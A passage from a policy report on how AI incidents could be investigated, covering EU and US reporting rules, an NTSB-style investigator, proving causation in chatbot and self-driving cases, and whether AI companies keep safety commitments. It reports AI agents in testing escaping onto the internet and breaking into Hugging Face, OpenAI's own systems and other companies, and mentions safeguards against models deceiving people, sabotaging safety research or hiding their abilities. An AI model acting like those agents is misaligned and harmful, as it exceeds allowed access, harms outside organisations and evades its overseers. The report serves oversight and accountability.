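One reason for doubt is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as the lawyer Zhang Ying explained in *Internet Law Review*. Most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased model, but the exemption would be much harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, maintained on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents (*Is Europe ready for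 rogue AI?*, The News International, 2026).

The Act is also not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

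The notification did not trigger an independent investigation, because EU rules do not require one. The Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August and first used them later that month, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), which summarises Euronews, both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation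 and monitoring of how people use models, but did not name the companies.

Under the AI Act, a company that ignores one of these requests or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The answers go to the Commission, however, and the public may never see them.

### Who can demand the records

Several other bodies can compel a company to produce evidence, but they have mostly used their powers on other subjects or have only begun to look at the intrusion.

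| Body | What it can compel | What it had opened |
|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the intrusion |
| Federal Trade Commission | Documents and written answers | Orders to seven companies in September 2025, about companion chatbots |
| European AI Office | Information and, where necessary, access to models | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
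| Courts | Documents and sworn testimony in a lawsuit | Suits by state attorneys general over ChatGPT's safety for its users |
| Congress | Documents and testimony, by committee subpoena | A probe by Senator Josh Hawley, and letters from other members |

Bonta's investigation could produce the most evidence about the intrusion, but state attorneys general usually keep what they collect confidential until they sue or settle. Common Dreams reports that several other attorneys general have expressed interest and that Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement.

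Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. A judge can order OpenAI to hand over records relevant to those claims, but these wouldn't normally include transcripts of a hacking test. Hugging Face could seek those transcripts if it sued, but as Zhang observed, it chose to work with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not publicly pursue a claim.

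Mission Local found that members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". Their letters have no legal force unless a committee follows them with a subpoena.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, wants to change the reporting laws themselves. Each of its recommendations addresses a weakness that the Hugging Face case exposed:

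| Recommendation | What it could have changed |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | Agents' earlier escapes onto the internet could have counted |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The unreleased model would clearly have been in scope |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI could not have decided whether to let investigators in |
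| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose agents they were |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators might have had exact times and fewer gaps |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI would have had less to lose by reporting in May |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Other developers could have checked their own tests sooner |

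The first recommendation would probably have made the biggest difference to the timing. OpenAI first saw an agent online around 26 May. If that had counted as a reportable near miss, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen around 10 June, a month before the attack. Responders found the package server takeover on 5 July. A 72-hour deadline for reporting it would have expired on 8 July, the day before Hugging Face's timeline begins, but a 15-day deadline would have expired a week after the attack ended. A prompt report would have helped only if someone at the state office had understood it and been able to persuade or order OpenAI to stop the tests.

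There is already some evidence that sharing lessons works. According to *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its records, and Anthropic found that its own models had broken into three companies months earlier.

Not all earlier proposals would have covered a case like this. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) called for a legal mandate modelled partly on nuclear power and aviation, but only for incidents after deployment, so it would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased model. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, defines incidents more broadly, to include near misses.

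In August, OpenAI itself asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but possibly not the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the legislative session was in its final days and it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

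### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House on 23 July 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would set up a system of licensed "independent verification organisations", outside experts who would evaluate whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds.

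Freedman and Hadfield support the bill, and Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of verification. They compare the verifiers to financial auditors and expect a market for verification to develop, which would give insurers a basis for pricing AI risks. They argue that without such bodies, the public learns about failures only if companies choose to disclose them. That was true of Anthropic's intrusions, which nobody detected at the time, but less true of the Hugging Face case, because the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

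A verifier of this kind would mostly do a different job from an accident investigator. It would examine a company's safeguards in advance, and might have noticed that OpenAI's package server gave agents a route to the internet. After an attack, someone would still have to work out what the agents did and why. A verifier that had approved the safeguards would be a poor choice to investigate, because it might have to report its own mistake.

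The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current two-year term ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then need to reintroduce it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expects a national law no earlier than early 2027, when the new Congress arrives.

### How the transport safety board works

Arnold and Llerena propose a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It would have the power to compel documents and testimony, staff who can examine the systems involved, and the ability to bring in outside experts such as METR.

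An airline must immediately notify the Board of an accident or certain serious incidents, and must preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and relevant records. The Board then takes control of the evidence and can issue subpoenas, inspect equipment and question employees.

The US National Transportation Safety Board also relies on help from the companies involved in an accident. Under its "party system", the airline, the aircraft manufacturer and the unions can send technical specialists to work under the Board's direction. They help establish the facts, but the Board's staff do the analysis and its members decide the probable cause. Lawyers and insurers cannot take part. An AI investigator could use OpenAI's engineers in the same way, without letting OpenAI choose which dates the investigation covers or edit the report.

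US law bars people from using the Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This lets the Board say what probably went wrong without deciding who should pay, and gives witnesses less reason to hold back. But courts can still use factual reports by the Board's investigators, and victims can gather their own evidence and sue. This seems a good compromise for AI too, because a company could speak openly to investigators without escaping responsibility for the harm.

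The analogy's most serious weakness is that people notice when a plane crashes, whereas an agent can break into a company without anyone realising. An investigator that waits for notifications would not have heard of Anthropic's intrusions until Anthropic searched its old transcripts. The investigator would need other ways to find cases, such as reports from victims and employees or random checks of developers' records.

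AI incidents also leave different evidence from air crashes. Regulators specify what a flight recorder must capture, but no comparable standard exists for AI agents, and a developer can delete or retrain a model before investigators arrive. However, an investigator who obtains the model can rerun it thousands of times, which is impossible with a crashed aircraft.

The Board cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. In aviation, it can send them to a regulator that can ground aircraft, but the United States has no equivalent regulator for AI. Without one, an AI board's findings might lead to little more than bad publicity. Attacks by people using AI would raise another problem, because the FBI would want to control the evidence in a criminal case.

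### Objections and replies

Reporting every small failure could take up a lot of developers' time. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief initial notice with details later, periodic reports for less urgent matters, and permission to combine and anonymise minor cases. They also propose that a federal investigation should open only on clear triggers, cover only the incident that triggered it, and be led by one agency. The triggers would have to be quite narrow, since full investigations are slow.

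Detailed incident reports could reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to repeat an intrusion. The National Transportation Safety Board has handled a similar problem for decades with cockpit voice recordings, which it cannot release, although it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. Illinois will let developers restrict auditors' notes and require them to read sensitive material on the premises. But if a state keeps every incident report secret, outside experts cannot spot mistakes in them. Arnold and Llerena say that outsiders, including staff at rival companies, raised many of the best questions about the intrusion through public discussion.

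A company that expects a lawsuit may avoid looking for problems or writing them down. In 2024, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggested safe harbours to protect companies from legal liability arising from their participation in reporting, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. According to act legal, the European Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

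In aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the regulator generally will not penalise them for an unintentional violation they have reported. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI safe harbour with similar limits could have encouraged OpenAI to report what it saw in May without excusing it for the attack in July.

Companies that voluntarily disclose the most attract the most criticism. A disclosure requirement would reduce this disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena warn that it must include minimum standards for risk assessments, because a company that had to report only what its assessments found could do fewer of them.

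Qualified independent investigators are scarce because most people who understand frontier models well enough to investigate them work for the companies that build them. Only 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety in 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Freedman and Hadfield reply that METR, Apollo Research, cybersecurity companies and large audit firms already have much of the necessary skill, and that steady demand would attract more people.

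This is probably right in the long run, but for now a government investigator would have to hire from a small group with ties to the companies. METR, for example, has staff inside Anthropic and received free use of models from OpenAI. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by paying for the computing and barring people from investigating companies they recently worked for. At first, that might leave very few people eligible for the job.

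## Showing that an AI system caused a harm

An investigator who has every record of what an AI did must still show that it caused the harm. Lawyers separate general causation (whether this kind of system can cause this kind of harm) from specific causation (whether it did so in this case). *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the manual that US judges consult on scientific evidence, uses smoking as an example. Studies in the 1950s found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. This finding helped establish general causation, but it could not identify which smokers would have developed cancer anyway.

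It is much less obvious that a chatbot can drive someone to suicide than that a car can kill a pedestrian. Even a family with a complete chat log may therefore still have to prove that chatbots can have this effect at all, a step that a crash investigator can skip to focus on the particular crash.

### The probability of causation

Suppose that 100 in every 10,000 people develop a condition without being exposed to something, and 150 in every 10,000 develop it with exposure. The relative risk (RR) is the risk with exposure divided by the risk without it, here 1.5. About 50 of the 150 exposed cases would not otherwise have happened, so the chance that exposure caused any one of them is 50/150, or 33%. In general:

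probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

An RR of 2 gives 50%, the threshold for "more likely than not", and an RR of 20 gives 95%. Some US courts have used this threshold as a test. In two 1982 cases about a nerve disorder that followed swine flu vaccination, judges reasoned that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, it had probably caused a given patient's illness. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes both cases.

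Green and colleagues warn that this works only under several conditions, and claims about AI could easily break most of them.

The study needs to have measured a causal effect. Distressed people may talk to chatbots more than others do, so heavy users could have three times the usual suicide rate even if chatbots harmed nobody.

The person must also resemble the people in the study. An average RR of about 1.5 could come from a fivefold risk in a vulnerable tenth of the population and a 1.1-fold risk in everyone else. The formula would give 33% for everyone, but the correct figures would be 80% for the vulnerable group and 9% for the rest.

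The exposure must act independently of other causes. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10 and asbestos by about 5, but the two together multiply it by 50 to 60, so neither figure alone gives the risk for a smoker who worked with asbestos. A chatbot that encourages someone during a manic episode might compound the risk in a similar way.

Even when these conditions hold, the formula gives only a minimum for the probability of causation. Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, points out that the formula leaves out cases where an exposure helps cause an illness the person would have developed anyway. An RR below 2 therefore does not show that causation is unlikely. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to treat the formula's result as the probability of causation.

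Evidence about the individual can raise the probability. Suppose a genetic condition accounts for half of the 100 background cases in the example, and tests show the patient doesn't have it. This leaves 50 background cases against 50 caused by the exposure, so an RR of 1.5 is now enough to reach 50%. Doctors who testify in court often rule out other known causes in this way. Green and colleagues accept the method only if general causation is already established and most of the competing causes are known. The newest edition of the manual, the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025), keeps much of the older chapter, according to Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*.

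### The Uber crash in Tempe

Cars provide the best evidence of specific causation because they carry so many instruments. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark but street-lit road, and she died. The transport safety board's report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the software's decisions from its logs:

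| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "other" and "vehicle" several times |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | Switched back to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second, as designed |
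| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Handed over control when the operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

Every time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept losing track of her movement across the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk.

Uber supplied this data, but investigators could check some of it. The Volvo's original control modules had separately recorded the car's movements, and their records matched Uber's. The operator told investigators that she had been looking at the test system's tablet just before the crash. The tablet had no record of her touching it, and a streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. A camera inside the car recorded her looking down for about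 five of the last six seconds before the crash.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The logs also make it possible to work out what would have prevented the crash. Police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, which would have stopped it from 44.6 mph in about 22 metres. The car was still nearly 50 metres from the woman when its software first classified her as a bicycle. Uber had set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with that braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below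 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was designed to respond to pedestrians.

Either an attentive operator or better software would probably have prevented the death. Both failures were causes in the ordinary sense, so it is incomplete to say only that "the AI killed her" or only that the operator did.

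### The Tesla crash in Key Largo

Uber gave investigators its data, but the plaintiffs in a Florida lawsuit against Tesla had to find the data themselves. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He looked down for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through a stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who sued Tesla along with her family.

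Electrek (2025), citing the trial transcript, reports that within about three minutes of the crash, the car had sent a file of camera and vehicle data to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy. Police and the plaintiffs spent years trying to get this file. Tesla said it could not find the data, so the plaintiffs hired Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs accidents, to examine the car's Autopilot computer. They also gave a forensic copy of its contents to a hacker known as greentheonly. According to The Washington Post, quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*, he found the data within minutes, marked for deletion, and also found confirmation that Tesla had received the file. The Spokesman-Review reports that he did not testify.

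The deletion is well documented, but it is harder to show that someone at Tesla meant to hide the file. Electrek calls Tesla's conduct deception. Law360 reported that a Tesla software engineer told the jury he had no explanation for the deletion.

The recovered data helped establish what the car had detected. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot detected the Tahoe but failed to warn the driver, and that Tesla should have stopped the system from working on roads it was not designed for. Tesla's expert testified that McGee had overridden Autopilot and was in control for the last 75 seconds. Both accounts could be true. The data could not show whether a warning would have made McGee look up in time, or whether he would have reached for his phone if Autopilot had not been available on that road.

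In August 2025, the jury found Tesla one-third responsible and McGee two-thirds. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, most of it punitive. Marquette University Law School said the suggestion that data had been deleted may have influenced the punitive award. Judge Beth Bloom later refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

A company can also control the comparison people use to judge a crash. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and the federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Investigators can check the car's speeds against its logs, but to check the 14 mph estimate,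 they would need to examine the model's assumptions, including whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph beside a school at drop-off time.

### Deaths and delusions linked to chatbots

Lawsuits over suicides and delusions rely heavily on chat logs. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in a US court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). The daughter had confided in ChatGPT on the night she died, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, and her mother blames the chatbot's design. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many plaintiffs in these lawsuits, announced a suit over the death of a 15-year-old.

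A complete log can show what the user and the chatbot wrote, when they wrote it, and whether the chatbot suggested getting help, but not what the user said to friends or doctors, or whether the user would have survived if they had never used the chatbot. Families can often recover conversations from a phone or an account, but screenshots are far weaker evidence than the matching server records. Only the company has those records, along with details such as the exact model version and any internal safety warnings, and families usually need a court's help to get them.

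Both sides in a lawsuit may rely on the same chat log. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, and replied that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, that it had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use. Over months of conversation, a chatbot could both urge a user to seek help and help him plan his death, so a jury would have to decide which replies mattered.

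A history of illness does not necessarily help the company. A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. His disorder alone could explain the delusions, but it could also have made him far more susceptible to the chatbot, like the vulnerable tenth in the earlier example. Medical records and messages from before he began using ChatGPT would help show whether his condition changed afterwards.

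Causation may be easier to prove when a chatbot gives medical advice. According to her parents' complaint, Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, cut her daily dose of the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero before her death in 2026, on a schedule that ChatGPT designed (EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*). Doctors already know that stopping such a drug can bring on seizures, so the parents have much less to prove about general causation. The chat log should record who first suggested stopping and whether ChatGPT warned her, and medical evidence may show whether a seizure killed her. The hardest part may be proving that she would not have stopped the drug anyway. No court has yet tested the claim.

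OpenAI can also win a lawsuit without disputing what ChatGPT wrote. A woman who sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If the judge agrees, the case could end before anyone examines causation in detail.

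Settlements also leave the question of causation open. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

Many of the private cases against OpenAI in California's state courts are now coordinated in one proceeding, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). In the eight state suits over ChatGPT's safety, filed in October, the states also cite the chatbot's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. A state may be able to prove that OpenAI misled the public without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so a state's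 victory would not necessarily help a family prove its case.

### What a study of chatbot users would need

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was more than a million people a week. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed these people, because there is no comparison with similar people who don't use it.

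Suicides among ChatGPT users are not enough to show that ChatGPT contributed to them. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide every year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of them would probably have recent conversations with it, and some of those conversations would look like strong evidence against it in court. Chatbots may also prevent some suicides, which would not lead to lawsuits.

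To have an 80% chance of detecting an RR of 1.5, researchers would need to follow roughly 900,000 users and 900,000 similar non-users for a year. They would also have to account for the possibility that people use chatbots more because they are already becoming ill.

Researchers could compare each person's chatbot use in the days before a crisis with that person's use in earlier weeks. This would control for anything that stays constant, such as a long-standing diagnosis, but not for a manic episode that keeps someone awake and talking to a chatbot all night. Researchers would need medical records and dated usage records held by chatbot companies.

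### A randomised trial of AI help in biology

Researchers can sometimes test general causation by experiment. AI companies and governments worry that language models could help novices make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, using a harmless virus for tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

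Random assignment solves the problem that makes chatbot users hard to study, because only chance could make one group more skilled or motivated at the start. Hong and colleagues also registered their main measure of success in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. One of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of AI companies and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

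The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters, multiplying it by about 2.6, or anything in between.

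So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish, which is an RR of about 2.3. The trial does not rule out that RR, but it does give good evidence against the 27% rate, because with four successes out of 77, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 13%.

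Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

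The trial measured how much mid-2025 models helped novices who had four hours of training in using them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. More skilled users might have benefited much more from the same models, and today's models are far more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But the models ran with the companies' safety filters switched off, so they may have helped more than the versions available to the public would have. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or carry out the whole process, so even the nine who succeeded had not shown that they could make a virus on their own.

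If someone made a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help, these figures would not be enough to determine whether the chatbot was responsible. The formula gives about 30% for an RR of 1.42 and 62% for an RR of 2.62, and the trial's results are also compatible with no effect. An investigator would learn more from the person's transcripts, looking for a step where the person was stuck, the chatbot supplied the answer, and an ordinary internet search would not have.

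## Whether AI companies keep their commitments

A company can break a promise about AI without harming anyone. To find out whether it has broken one, an investigator compares the promise's wording with what the company did. The wording is usually public, but most of the evidence of what the company did is in its own files.

### What makes a promise checkable

Outsiders can check a promise most easily if its text states who will do what, by when, and how they will show they have done it. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed on 10 May with nothing published, so anyone checking xAI's website could see that it had broken the promise. xAI published the revised version in August.

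In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over a set period, for research into controlling AI systems smarter than people. This promise was much harder to check because OpenAI didn't commit to publishing how much computing power the research team received.

| Promise | What | By when | Shown how |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February 2025 | A revised safety framework | Within three months | By publishing it |
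| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% of the computing power secured to date | Over four years | Not stated |
| Companies' commitments to the White House, 2023 | "Protecting children", among others | Not stated | Mostly not stated |

### Scoring the White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the companies had kept them.

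The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the commitment required, and 0 otherwise. The researchers did not use leaks, news reports or outside analysis.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
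| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| The other ten | 13% to 53% |

The average was about 53%. Apple came last, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. This agreement is weaker than the percentage suggests, because companies met about half of the indicators and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.5. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, and settled the disputed scores by discussion.

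Watermarking, which helps people recognise AI-generated images and audio, had the highest average score at 92%. But many companies got these points automatically because they don't make image or audio models. The eight that do averaged 84%.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the second figure must be wrong. No company met all three indicators, so even if the other five had each met two, the average would have been only 21%.

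### What silence proves

A company could score zero on a commitment in this study without having broken it, because the companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. A company with a zero for security may have protected its model weights well without publishing the details, which could help a thief.

A score of 1 can also be generous, because Wang and colleagues chose to credit any constructive step, even if the company did something else that contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

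A company's silence about a promise is stronger evidence that it broke the promise if companies that keep such promises usually publish proof. Suppose half of all companies keep a certain promise, and those that break it never publish convincing evidence that they kept it. If 90% of the companies that keep it publish proof, there is a 9% chance that a silent company kept it. If 20% publish proof, as might happen with security promises, the chance is 44%. If a company promised to publish something by a deadline, as xAI did, and didn't, it broke its promise.

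Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to meet it and which of those actions they would not have taken without the commitment. Otherwise, a company can take credit for things it was already doing.

### Grades and trackers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five grades in the D range. In 2026, Forkast reported that the index had warned that leading developers were quietly retreating from their safety commitments.

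The grades reflect both how good a company's safety practices are and whether it keeps its promises, so a company that promised almost nothing could keep every promise and still get a D.

A log of individual promises is useful for checking whether companies keep them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a dashboard called Watchtower that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and what the group considers violations. It reports that when a commitment conflicts with releasing a model, companies seem to put the release first (The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). The group looks for failures, so its log can't show how often companies kept a promise that was hard to keep. But readers can check each entry if they have the old text of the policy. Investigators should archive policies when companies publish them, because a company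 can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first.

### Did OpenAI break its own rules with GPT-5.3-Codex?

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in breach of its own safety framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that the model was the company's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity risk under that framework, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but was treating it as high-risk as a precaution.

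According to Fortune, the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These are meant to stop the model itself from going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. The safeguards OpenAI listed at launch, such as restricted access to the most advanced capabilities, were meant mostly to prevent people from misusing the model.

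Breaking a safety commitment could be illegal. California's SB 53 requires AI developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars them from misleading statements about whether they have. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It argued that the extra safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its internal experts, relying partly on indirect tests, had found that the model lacked this ability. But it conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

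| Part of the accusation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI treated the model as "high" for cybersecurity | OpenAI announced it |
| The safeguards were not in place | OpenAI argued that it did not need them |
| A "high" rating alone requires the safeguards | Disputed reading of the framework |
| Even on OpenAI's reading, the model was autonomous enough to need them | OpenAI's internal tests and judgement |

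The dispute was therefore mainly about what the promise meant. OpenAI's reading is reasonable as a safety policy, because a model that cannot work alone for long is less likely to carry out an attack alone. However, OpenAI explained this reading only when it released the model, in a document about that model. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This seems right, because a company is hardly bound by a promise if it can decide what the promise means when it has to keep it.

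Proving that OpenAI broke the law would still be difficult. SB 53 exempts a company's good-faith statements about compliance if they were reasonable in the circumstances, and an admittedly ambiguous text makes that defence easier. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, an investigator would need either permission to test the model or both the autonomy tests and the records of the internal decision.

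The state attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No enforcement action over the release is publicly known.

A similar dispute began in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the "critical" threshold, the framework's highest for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before continuing development. The attack gave Calvin much stronger evidence of the model's abilities than critics had in February, but OpenAI still decides whether its own models have reached the threshold.

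### What insiders have revealed

Insiders can report whether a company kept a promise when there is no public evidence either way. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that a research team at OpenAI had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power it had been promised, and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Because OpenAI had just disbanded the team, it could not credibly reply that it had four years to deliver.

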